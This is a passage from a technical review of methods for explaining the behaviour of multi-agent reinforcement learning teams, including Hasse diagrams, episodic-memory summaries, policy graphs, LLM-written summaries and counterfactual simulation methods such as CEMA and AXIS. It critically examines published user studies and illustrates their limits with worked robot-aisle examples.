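1. For agent 1, it creates a node for A, a node for C, and arrows from the start to A and from A to C.
2. For agent 2, it creates a node for B with an arrow from the start. C already has a node, so the program adds agent 2's name to it and draws an arrow from B to C.
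3. For agent 3, it creates a node for D with an arrow from the start.
4. It deletes any arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. There are none here, but if a fourth agent had begun by helping with C, the program would have drawn an arrow from the start to C and would now remove it.

The finished diagram has three routes, with the agents' numbers in brackets:

$$\text{start}\to A\,(1)\to C\,(1,2)\qquad \text{start}\to B\,(2)\to C\,(1,2)\qquad \text{start}\to D\,(3)$$

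A and B precede C, which agents 1 and 2 completed together. Either A or B may have come first, and D may have come at any point. Eight orders fit this diagram, but a chart with fixed columns could show only one of them.

Boggess and colleagues interpret an arrow as meaning that one task must precede another, but a single episode shows only that it did. Agent 1 may have needed to finish A to make C possible, or it may have done A first only because A was on the way to C. The arrow looks the same in both cases. Engineers can find out which is true by making the agent skip A in a simulator.

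The paper proves that a diagram of one episode is correct and complete. Correct means that the tasks of any one agent appear along every route in the order that agent did them. Complete means that, for each agent, some route includes every task that agent did. For agent 1, this is the route from the start through A to C.

The proof depends on two conditions. One is that all the agents sharing a task finish it at the same moment. Suppose agent 1 finishes its part of C at step 5 and another task, E, at step 6, while agent 2 finishes B at step 8 and its part of C at step 9. The diagram leads from B through C to E, so it puts B before E, although B ended two steps later. Each agent's own list is in the right order, so the diagram passes the formal test even though it gives the wrong order for the team. If the two agents also share E and finish their parts of C and E in opposite orders, the arrows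 form a circle and the guarantee fails.

The other condition is that no task recurs. Suppose an agent does A, then B, then A again. The program creates A and B with an arrow between them, finds that A already has a node, and draws an arrow back to it:

$$\text{start}\to A\to B\to A$$

If an agent does task A, then B, then A again, A comes both before and after B, so the graph is no longer a Hasse diagram. This will happen often with warehouse robots, which repeat the same jobs all day. Numbering the repeats solves the problem for one agent, but a shared task can have a different number for each agent. If agent 1 does A alone and then does it again with agent 2, the shared task is agent 1's second A and agent 2's first. The program has to match the two by time or by the reward the agents share.

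#### One episode against a hundred

The diagrams look remarkably compact in the paper's comparison with a baseline, which draws a separate graph for each agent. These are the results for the largest version of each simulated task:

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Average nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
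| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

The comparison is unfair to the baseline because one diagram covers one episode, whereas the baseline shows all the task sequences from 100 episodes. Each diagram has one node per task plus the start, so its size does not measure how regular the team's behaviour is. In search and rescue, the 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. Showing all of them would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534.

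Boggess and colleagues note that these 100 diagrams have only six different arrow counts, and they take this as a sign of regular structure. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe opposite behaviour. For example, if one team does A before B and another does B before A, while a third task stays unordered in both, each diagram has three arrows. They also suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but there is no most frequent diagram when all 100 are different.

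Some of this variety may come only from which of the nine robots did each task. Engineers can remove the robots' names, or replace them with the type of robot, and count again. They can also summarise all the episodes by the order of each pair of tasks, for example "A came before C in 83 of 100 episodes, after it in 5, and in an unknown order in 12." Seven tasks make only 21 pairs. But separate pairs don't show which orders occur together in the same episode.

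#### What people learned from the diagrams

In the study of these summaries, 20 people saw a table of who does which task and a list of ordering rules, rather than the graphs. The table and rules were derived from Hasse diagrams and covered the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the summaries significantly higher only for completeness, as in the earlier study of charts, and took about as long to answer with both methods.

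Part of the advantage may come from a weakness of the baseline, which highlights each agent's most likely sequence separately. A constructed example shows how this can mislead:

| Share of episodes | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | checks the stairs | fights the fire |
| 35% | rescues the victim | removes the obstacle |
| 25% | rescues the victim | fights the fire |

Robot 1 most often rescues the victim (60%), and robot 2 most often fights the fire (65%). A reader who combines the two highlighted sequences gets the rarest of the three plans. Any summary of joint plans would avoid this mistake, even one that lists all tasks in a fixed order. The study is therefore good evidence for showing whole plans with their frequencies, but weaker evidence that people benefit from seeing which tasks have no fixed order.

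If the policies change between episodes, each diagram still accurately records its own episode, but the frequencies combine old and new behaviour and may not accurately describe either. Engineers should label every diagram with its checkpoint and count each checkpoint separately, including when they use sets of diagrams to answer questions about particular tasks. The researchers summarised policies after training. They also tested agents that had learned independently, but these agents had trouble converging in the larger foraging and warehouse tasks, so the results for them come from smaller versions.

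### Keeping what several agents do at once

Charts and Hasse diagrams require a list of tasks, but some environments have no obvious list, such as one where three agents tilt a platform to roll a ball to a target. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore build their summary in *MEASE* from the agents' basic actions. They trained each team until its performance was high and stable, froze the policies, and recorded 1,000 episodes per task.

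The recordings go into an episodic memory, a network that stores examples of behaviour in a readable form. Each event specifies which agent acted, what it did and when. The memory compares a new event with its stored patterns and either merges it with a match or stores it as a new pattern. It then does the same for whole episodes. To preserve the order of events, it weakens older ones at every step. If each loses 10% of its strength per step, three successive events have relative strengths of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

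In the platform task, the memory reduced 99,964 events to 3,883 patterns and the 1,000 episodes to 59 typical ones. In the longest task, in which four tanks fight their way across a StarCraft map, it reduced 44,500 events to 17,608 patterns and produced 58 typical episodes. The number of events fell about 26-fold in the platform task but only 2.5-fold in the StarCraft task. The number of typical episodes also depends on how similar two episodes must be before the memory merges them. Wai and colleagues set this threshold at a lenient 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the team doesn't necessarily have exactly 59 strategies in the platform task.

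The program then divides the episode into equal time intervals and averages the stored events in each one, giving more weight to events that match the interval's times more closely. After that, it keeps only the actions that at least $M$ agents share:

$$s_k=\left\{(a,c): c=\left|\{i:a_k^i=a\}\right|\ge M\right\}$$

Here $a_k^i$ is agent $i$'s action in interval $k$, $c$ is the number of agents that took action $a$, and $s_k$ is what remains for the summary. The researchers set $M$ to 2. Finally, the program merges neighbouring intervals with the same content.

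For a short battle between two groups of four tanks, the summary shows the team moving away from the enemy, spreading out north and south, moving away again and then advancing. The tanks then concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn. This is far easier to follow than 30 steps of separate commands. According to Wai and colleagues, filtering and merging typically shorten an episode by 90–95%. With an earlier version of the method, described in Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, an episode of 254 steps becomes 60 intervals and, after merging, 26 lines, a reduction of about 90%.

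#### The action that only one agent takes

The rule that at least two agents must share an action causes problems whenever agents divide the work. At the narrow aisle, robot A goes while robot B waits. Only one robot takes each action, so the program deletes both actions, and the summary omits the place where the robots most need to coordinate.

The omission can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose three robots wait at a locked gate while a fourth opens it, and then all four drive through.

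| Interval | Robots 1, 2 and 3 | Robot 4 | Summary with $M=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | opens the gate | wait |
| 2 | drive through | drives through | drive through |

A team that followed the summary "wait, then drive through" would never get past the gate. Lowering $M$ to 1 would keep the decisive action, but also every irrelevant action by any robot.

A shared action also doesn't prove that agents are coordinating. The three agents in the platform task have nine possible movements, and if they all moved at random, at least two would choose the same one in about 31% of steps. With 20 agents and nine movements, at least three agents must always share one. So a value of $M$ that is strict for a small team is almost meaningless for a large one. A better rule would also keep a single agent's action if replacing it sharply lowers the team's return. Robot 4's action at the gate would clearly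 pass this test.

The summary also omits the agents' names and the circumstances in which they acted. "Two go north and two go south" does not identify which two went each way. In the long tank battle example, many lines after the fighting show at least two tanks doing nothing while others move on. In the StarCraft benchmark behind this task, "do nothing" is the action of destroyed units, so those tanks had probably been destroyed. A reader who sees only the summary might think they were standing guard. Wai and colleagues suggest adding state information in future work.

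Thirty-one people watched ten games without explanations and then with them, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were 3.9, 3.8 and 3.8 for the short battle, and 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 for the long one. The 2024 study also found broad agreement that such summaries were clear and useful. But these studies did not ask people to predict what the tanks would do or compare the summaries with another kind of explanation. A viewer who never learns that a lone tank's action is missing may well give the summary a high rating. Wai and colleagues also ran the summaries as strategies, which is a stricter test.

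The memory can learn from new episodes without retraining or losing its old patterns. Retaining old patterns is a disadvantage when the team keeps learning, because behaviour the agents have abandoned still enters the averages. The memory cannot separate old behaviour from new because it records the step within an episode, not the stage of training. Each episode already has a label for winning or losing, so engineers could add a similar label for the training checkpoint. Starting a new memory for each checkpoint would be simpler.

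### Graphs of what an agent tends to do next

Engineers can keep the whole network of observed transitions and query it, instead of selecting one sequence. In a policy graph, each node is a situation described by a set of features, and each arrow gives an action and the probability that the agent takes it and reaches the next situation. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) applies policy graphs to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The researchers trained agents for five kitchens and built the graphs from 1,500 episodes per kitchen. Up to ten features described what each cook was holding, the state of the pots, the directions to important objects and where the partner was.

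As a check on the graphs, new agents used them to choose actions. In most kitchens, these agents did reasonably well without any features about the partner. In a kitchen that separated the ingredients so that neither cook could make soup alone, they needed the partner's position to do well. A summary that omits the partner may therefore be adequate for some layouts of the same game but not others.

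It also matters whether the graph keeps all actions or only the most probable one. In two kitchens, agents that always took the most probable action did better than the originals, so the simplified graph described a more consistent agent than the real one. In a kitchen where the cooks had to avoid blocking each other, those agents failed to function, while agents that used all the probabilities did almost as well as the originals. The researchers recommend keeping all the probabilities for explanations. This gives readers more to read, and no graph can cover all of the more than 37 million situations that the ten features allow.

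For a learning team, engineers can separate the probabilities on the arrows into two parts:

$$P(s',a\mid s)=\pi_i(a\mid s)\,T_i(s'\mid s,a)$$

The first factor is the agent's own policy, and the second is the environment as the agent experiences it, including its partners. Suppose A always goes at the aisle. When B goes in 10% of encounters, A's arrow for going leads to the far end with probability 0.9 and to a jam with probability 0.1. When B goes in 60%, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases they add up to 1, which is A's probability of going, so A has not changed and the difference must come from B. Separating the two factors requires a graph for each checkpoint, because pooled data would mix the two versions of B.

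*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) derives intentions from such a graph. It measures an agent's intention to fulfil a desire as the total probability of all paths from the present situation that fulfil it. If A wants to reach the far end and a jam ends the attempt, its intention is 0.9 when B rarely goes and 0.4 when B often goes, even though A behaves the same way in both cases. In a team, a falling score may therefore mean that the partner has become an obstacle, not that the agent has given up its goal.

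### Written summaries by language models

A large language model can summarise recorded episodes in prose. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested this with single agents in small grid worlds. A program described each observation and action in words, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised 50 episodes per agent. Because its answers varied, the researchers generated ten summaries and chose one of medium similarity to the average, since those closest to the average tended to be too general and those furthest from it too specific.

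Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed about 82% of the model's points. Both figures count partial matches as half. All the students rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which sounds plausible for an agent in a maze. The students' judgement is limited too, because they also inferred the agents' strategies from watching them.

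In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video, a figure that *From Actions to Words* also reports. But when people had to match a summary to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of the three questions. On one question, people were significantly more confident with the written summary. Some participants liked that the text explained why an agent acted as it did. The model had seen only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so these reasons were its own interpretation.

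For a team, the descriptions would have to include every agent and align their actions in time, or the model could not identify which agent was responding to which. Admoni and colleagues gave their model episodes from one trained policy. If the agents' policies had changed halfway through the 50 episodes, the model might have described the agents as inconsistent or blended the old and new behaviour into one strategy. Labelling each episode with its training checkpoint would at least let the model report a change.

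*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a language model's behaviour changed as it was trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. A second model summarised each game, reducing about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000. It then condensed 36 game summaries from each training batch into one batch summary. A third model read the 50 batch summaries from two training runs in order and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the first model's behaviour had changed. The training algorithm collects a whole batch before it updates the first model, so no batch summary mixes different versions of that model's policy.

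Three Diplomacy experts rated the hypotheses highly, but only 3 of the 14 proved useful in an automated test. Language models had to decide which of two excerpts came from earlier in training, first without a hypothesis and then with it. Yan and colleagues found in a second study that most of these hypotheses did not help people either. The automated test favours hypotheses about habits that are visible in a few sentences, because each excerpt was only 250 tokens long. Many of the hypotheses that the researchers derived from recurring features of the text describe such habits, such as switching languages or talking like Napoleon, and 26 of these 29 hypotheses passed. "Proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers" may be a true description of the player's development, but a short excerpt rarely contains both the proposal and the attack.

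## Explaining a single decision by one agent

A summary can show that robot A usually goes first at the aisle, but a warehouse manager may want to know why it waited this morning. Some methods search recorded episodes for the conditions under which an agent acts. Others rerun the situation in a simulator with something changed. Searching records is quick, but it shows only which circumstances accompanied a decision, not what would have happened if they had been different.

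### From situations to conditions

To find conditions, a program first turns every recorded situation into a row of yes-or-no features chosen by a person. Suppose the features at the aisle are whether B is at the far end, whether A is carrying a load, and whether A's battery is low. In this constructed record, 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| B at the far end | A loaded | A's battery low | What A does |
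|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | waits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | waits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | goes |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | goes |

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, then finds the shortest condition that separates waiting from going. It merges two rows that have the same action and differ in only one feature by dropping that feature. The two rows for waiting differ only in the battery, so they become "B is at the far end and A is not loaded". The algorithm repeats this until no more rows can be merged, then picks the smallest set of merged rows that covers every case. For going, the result is "B is not at the far end, or A is loaded".

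The result also depends on how the program treats combinations that never occurred. Suppose A never met B while carrying a load. If the program can treat those missing cases as ones where A waits, the condition simplifies to "A waits if B is at the far end". This fits the whole record but is wrong when A is carrying a load.

### "Must" and "may"

Boggess and colleagues use this algorithm in their 2026 method for decentralised teams. The method answers three types of question: when certain agents do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what the team does next. It starts from Hasse diagrams, which show as much of the task order in each episode as can be worked out from the agents' separate records. In the example from the previous section, agents 1 and 2 complete C together after A and B, while agent 3 does D at an unknown time. A user might ask when agents 1 and 2 do C.

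1. The program finds C in every diagram in which these two agents completed it.
2. It checks which tasks have a known order relative to C. A and B do, but D does not, so "D is complete" goes on a list of uncertain features.
3. It turns each point in the diagrams into a row of features and counts the uncertain ones as true.
4. It applies the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to separate the points that match the question from all the others.
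5. It puts the result into a sentence template, with "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones.

The answer is that agents 1 and 2 must both work on C, A and B must be complete, and D may need to be complete. Counting uncertain features as true makes the program less likely to overlook a requirement. But "may" covers both a task the agents have to wait for and one that happened to be under way elsewhere, so D may have nothing to do with C. "Must" is also too strong, because the arrows in a Hasse diagram show that one task comes before another, not that it is necessary.

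To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the user's situation with the cases in which the agents succeeded and reports what is missing. If only A is complete, B is missing, and possibly D.

To answer a "what next" question, the program lists as certain every task that comes directly after task C in any of the diagrams. A second list contains tasks that may come next because their order relative to C is unknown. The first list overstates certainty because it pools all the episodes. If D follows C in one episode and E follows it in the other 99, the program lists both D and E as certain. In the largest warehouse test, which had 19 tasks, it listed 9 certain and 11 possible successors, so at least one task was apparently on both lists. Showing how often each task came next would be more accurate.

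### When every condition is uncertain

Boggess and colleagues compared the length of their answers to "when" questions with a baseline that explains each agent separately and then merges the explanations:

| Environment | Certain features | Uncertain features | Features in the baseline, all certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 153 | 267 |
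| Pressure plates | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer lists 153 conditions that may be necessary and none that definitely are, so it isn't helpful. The researchers attribute this to the robots working largely out of step with one another. The diagrams support this explanation, since they average 20 nodes and 19 arrows, which is what four separate chains of deliveries would produce if the robots shared no tasks. Without a shared task to link two chains, the program can't determine which of two robots' deliveries came first. The baseline is worse in one respect, because it presents 267 conditions as certain even though it can't determine the order either.

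Much of this uncertainty comes from what the records leave out. A simulator has a shared clock, so engineers can record when each task ended and recover the order in which the tasks finished in every episode.

Twenty-one people tested the explanations on a search-and-rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered two questions of every type with each method. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what next", measured in standard deviations of the individual improvements. They also rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, and took no longer to answer with them.

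These effects are very large, but part of the advantage came from the questions themselves. In one, people had to select every task that could occur next, and only the new explanations listed possible tasks as well as certain ones. The study therefore shows that people can use "may" correctly when the list is short, but no participant had to work with 153 uncertain conditions.

### Asking for a different plan

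A user may also ask about a whole sequence, such as "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle before robot 2 fights the fire alone?" Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, developed a method for this. It first checks whether the team could follow the requested plan at all. The user specifies only the tasks they care about, and everything else may happen at any time. The program translates the request into a logical formula, which for three tasks $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ is

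$$\varphi=P_{>0}\left[\Diamond\left(\tau_1\wedge\Diamond\left(\tau_2\wedge\Diamond\,\tau_3\right)\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula is true if the team has a probability above zero of completing $\tau_1$, then $\tau_2$, then $\tau_3$. A program called a model checker searches a network of recorded transitions for a path that satisfies the formula.

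If the network contains no such path, the recordings may have missed it. The program therefore ranks the points in the network by how much of the requested plan the team has completed there. It runs ten new simulations of at most 50 steps each from the highest-ranked points and adds the results to the network. It produces an explanation only if the plan still fails.

In the paper's example, the user wants robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, then robot 1 to rescue the victim, and then robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. The first step fails. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds that the fire has to be out before anyone removes the obstacle, so the program moves the firefighting step to the front and checks the plan again. This time the rescue fails because robot 1 needs robot 3's help. The program adds robot 3 to the rescue, and the third version passes. The user gets the reasons for both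 failures and a plan that should work.

The method handled teams of up to nine agents. Checking a feasible plan took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds, and explaining an infeasible one took 2.2 to 126.8 seconds.

A "yes" means only that the team could follow the plan, even if it would do so just once in a thousand episodes. It can also be wrong, because a path through the network may join pieces of different episodes, as the charts in the previous section may. A "no" is uncertain too. If the team continues in the requested way in 5% of runs from a promising point, ten new runs from there will all miss it about 60% of the time.

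In one study, 88 people read why one plan would fail and then judged whether another plan was feasible. They got 3.1 of 4 questions right with the new method, which explained every failure, and only 0.6 with an adapted single-agent method, which explained only the first. Guessing between yes and no would have given about 2, so people using the single-agent explanations must often have answered "not sure" or been misled. Half of the plans had more than one failure. The comparison is good evidence for reporting every failure, but it doesn't show whether the new method is better than others that also do this.

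### Sampling other ways it could have gone

A decision may also depend on events a few steps earlier. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) presents PEIM, a method that displays each agent's recent decisions together with the features that most influenced them. In StarCraft battles, PEIM revealed individual habits such as fleeing and joint tactics such as several units firing at one enemy. Such a history helps people see what an agent was responding to. Engineers have to run a simulation to find out what the agent would have done if its partners had acted differently.

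Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a method called CEMA. In one of their examples, a self-driving car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA answers in three steps:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued from there. For each one, it records what the other cars did, whether the self-driving car changed lanes, and how well the trip went in terms of travel time, collisions and comfort.
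3. It looks for patterns across the 100 simulated worlds.

CEMA explains a lane change by its causes in the traffic and by the car's purpose. To find the causes, it describes the other cars by features such as "decelerates" or "is slower than us" and fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight for predicting the lane change. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. To find the purpose, CEMA compares the average rewards in the worlds with and without a lane change and reports the largest differences. The passenger learns that changing lanes shortens the trip because the other car is slower and decelerating.

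The worlds come from the car's own predictions, which may give some behaviour a probability of zero. CEMA therefore adds a small amount $\alpha$ to the probability $\theta_i$ of each of $d$ possibilities:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\theta_i+\alpha}{1+d\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, as in the experiments, probabilities of 98%, 2% and 0% become about 83%, 9% and 8%. Rare behaviour then occurs often enough for a comparison, but how often something happens in the 100 worlds no longer shows how likely it is on the road.

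Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four situations: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a queue of cars. Its explanations agreed with those of the driving software's developers. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers added traffic to the lane change, up to 20 vehicles and 180 features. The rankings were also stable with far fewer than 100 samples, and when the predictions about other cars became much less accurate.

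They also asked 54 people to explain the same situations, and another 200 to rate the best of these explanations alongside CEMA's. The raters scored CEMA's at least as highly. People who had seen explanations trusted the car slightly more, but this doesn't show that they could predict what it would do any better.

CEMA's comparison of rewards can mislead because the car chooses its action in response to the traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues model the comparison on randomised trials, but in a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Suppose car A can see what car B is about to do. A goes when B waits, which earns A 5, and waits when B goes, which earns A 2. Across many simulated encounters, going earns A 3 more than waiting on average. But whenever B goes, going would earn A 12 less than waiting. Engineers can avoid this error by running every sampled world twice, once with each action,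 and subtracting one reward from the other.

The traffic causes have a related weakness. A car that is about to turn decelerates and becomes slower than the car behind it. These features nearly always occur together, so the regression provides little evidence about which of them mattered.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method for explaining the actions of several agents. CEMA samples worlds broadly and identifies the causes afterwards, whereas AXIS has a language model choose which worlds to try. The model receives the user's question and a written description of what happened. In each round, it sends the simulator one of four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, change what one does from a given moment, or report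 what one was doing. It then reads the result and drafts an explanation. After ten rounds, or earlier if the model decides it has enough information, it writes the final answer.

The simulator works with numbers for steering and acceleration, so a program translates between these and named manoeuvres such as "change lane left". Here is what the model tried in one example, where the user asked why vehicle 0 changed lanes:

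| Command | Result | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| Make vehicle 0 stay in its lane | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying was less safe and less efficient |
| Report on vehicle 1 | It was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was moving into vehicle 0's lane |
| Report on vehicle 2 | It was yielding | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

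The first two conclusions rest on experiments, but for the last one the model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing. It should have removed vehicle 2 to test whether that vehicle had any influence.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving situations with up to five vehicles. In five of them everyone drove sensibly, in two another driver behaved irrationally, and in three a vehicle was hidden from view. Each of five language models explained the situations with and without the simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human participants. It rated how correct each explanation was compared with an expert's, and used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In each cell, the first figure is without the simulator and the second is with it. (The paper's list of models includes o1, but its results are for o4-mini.)

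| Language model | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the draft that scored best on correctness and preference combined, out of an average of about five rounds. If all drafts were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five would still score about 0.58 higher than a single explanation. That is more than four of the five gains in the table. Some gain may well be real, since drafts from several individual rounds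 also beat the baseline on average. But a fair test would use the final answer, because a user has no judge to pick the best draft.

The prediction results are encouraging but uncertain because the samples seem small. The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with about 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% amounts to three more correct answers. Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored high on correctness but did not improve predictions. The researchers think its answers confused the judge because they were longer and included more causes.

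The models did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden. Their questions seemed to be based on everyone following the rules, and they never had the simulator make a vehicle drive irrationally. Newer models may produce better questions, but any method of this kind can miss a cause that its questions don't test. CEMA's random sampling depends less on good questions, although it too can only find behaviour that its predictions allow for.

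### What the partner does in the imagined case

Suppose B has been going in 60% of encounters, so $q=0.6$, and in the encounter somebody is asking about, A waited and B went. Whether waiting was right depends on what the explanation assumes about B:

| Assumption about B | Value to A of going | Value to A of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| B does exactly what it did this time | −10 | 2 |
| B keeps its policy and goes in 60% of encounters | −4 | 1.2 |
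| B sees what A does and reacts, yielding if A goes | 5 | 2 |
| B learns from many encounters | −4 at first, later 5 | 1.2 at first, later 2 |

Going is a mistake in the first two rows and the better choice in the third. In the fourth, the better choice depends on how far ahead A's designers look. Suppose B's probability of going moves a tenth of the way towards 0 after every encounter in which A goes, and a tenth of the way towards 1 after every encounter in which A waits. After $n$ encounters, always going earns A $5-9\times0.9^n$ in the next one, and always waiting earns $2-0.8\times0.9^n$. Going earns less in each of the first ten encounters, and its total overtakes that of waiting only after 26. An explanation that allows for B's learning must therefore specify a time span.

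Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, work out how much of an action's effect comes from the other agents' reactions. They keep every policy fixed but let later actions change in response. They also infer the chance events from the recorded episode and try to preserve them. This inference requires an extra assumption, because several models of chance can fit the same data but imply different answers about what would have happened.

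The aisle shows how the calculation works if A moves a moment before B and B can see it. In fact, A waited and B went. Had A gone, B would have yielded. These are A's rewards for the four possible combinations:

| | B goes, as it did | B yields, as it would have |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits, as it did** | 2 | 0 |
| **A goes instead** | −10 | 5 |

Going would have raised A's reward from 2 to 5, a total effect of 3. If only B's behaviour changes, the reward falls from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. If only A's action changes, it falls from 2 to −10, an effect of −12. These two effects add up to −14, not 3, because going raises the reward only if B yields. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the effect of A's action after B's behaviour has changed. The reward then rises from 0 to 5, so the two parts are −2 and 5, which add up to 3. Changing A's action first would instead give −12 and 15,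 so the split depends on the order, as with the checkpoint swaps described earlier.

In their medical example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of succeeding. Of this effect, 45.6% comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition. Percentages are clear here because both parts are positive, but in the aisle example they would be −67% and 167%, which few readers would understand.

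The simulation methods also differ in whether other vehicles can react. In CEMA's driving tests, the software samples the other cars' paths from its predictions, so those cars do not adjust to what the self-driving car does in a given simulation. AXIS changes one vehicle and lets the others continue under their own driving programs, so they can react. Neither method lets the other agents learn new policies, so the explanations apply only to the policies in the simulator.

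Which assumption is right depends on the question. To judge what would have happened this morning, engineers should hold fixed whatever B could not have changed in response to A. To predict similar encounters tomorrow, they should use B's current policy, including any reactions it has learned. To predict the effect of reprogramming A to always go, they have to let B learn as well. They can check whether B reacts to A by placing A in the aisle in a simulator and running B's latest checkpoint.

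A usable explanation states both the result and the assumptions behind it. For example, "A waited because B goes in 60% of encounters here and can't see A in time to yield. If A had gone, it would have lost 4 on average." If the manager then installs a sensor that lets B see A coming, readers can tell which part of the explanation no longer holds.

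## Choosing between a summary and individual explanations

Nine robots that each act 100 times make 900 decisions in one episode. If a person takes 20 seconds to read the explanation of one decision, reading all 900 takes 5 hours, while reading ten takes about 3 minutes. Few people will spend 5 hours on an episode that lasted a few minutes, so most have to choose between a short summary and detailed explanations of a few decisions.

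Summaries and individual explanations also differ in how much computation they need and how long they stay true. The table is based on the assumptions that explaining a decision takes 100 simulations, as in CEMA's driving tests, and that each update to the team's policies has a 3% chance of making any one explanation false, independently of the others.

| | One decision | Ten selected decisions | All 900 decisions |
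|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 20 seconds | 200 seconds | 5 hours |
| Share of decisions covered | 0.1% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Simulations | 100 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that everything is still true after one update | 97% | 74% | almost 0 |

Summaries go out of date piece by piece, so they are less fragile than the last row suggests. After ten updates, a summary of ten decisions has only about a 5% chance of being entirely correct, but on average more than seven of its ten items still are. In a real team, the changes also come in clusters, because every explanation that depends on robot B can fail at once when B starts behaving differently at the aisle. Engineers can prepare for this by noting beside each item which partners it depends on.

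Summaries differ in how much they cover. "A crosses before B in 83 of 100 encounters" covers a hundred encounters, and a program can count them in recorded episodes without further simulation, but it doesn't explain any of them. Ten clips show ten moments in much more detail, but Admoni and colleagues object that viewers have to work out the general pattern themselves.

### True explanations that add up to a false picture

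In the earlier rescue example, combining each robot's most likely task gave the rarest of the three plans. It can even give a plan that never occurs. Suppose that robots 1 and 2 share the narrow aisle, and that each can cross it (X), wait (Y) or charge its battery (Z). Only three combinations ever occur:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| crosses (X) | waits (Y) | 0.4 |
| waits (Y) | crosses (X) | 0.3 |
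| charges (Z) | crosses (X) | 0.3 |

Robot 1 crosses with probability 0.4, more often than it waits or charges, and Robot 2 crosses with probability 0.6. Crossing is therefore the most likely task for each robot, but they never cross at the same time. A manager who reads a separate explanation for each robot and multiplies the two probabilities would expect a jam in 24% of cases, and might pay to widen the aisle unnecessarily.

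More precise figures for each robot would not help. If one robot crosses with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, the probability that both cross can be anything in this range:

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both cross})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

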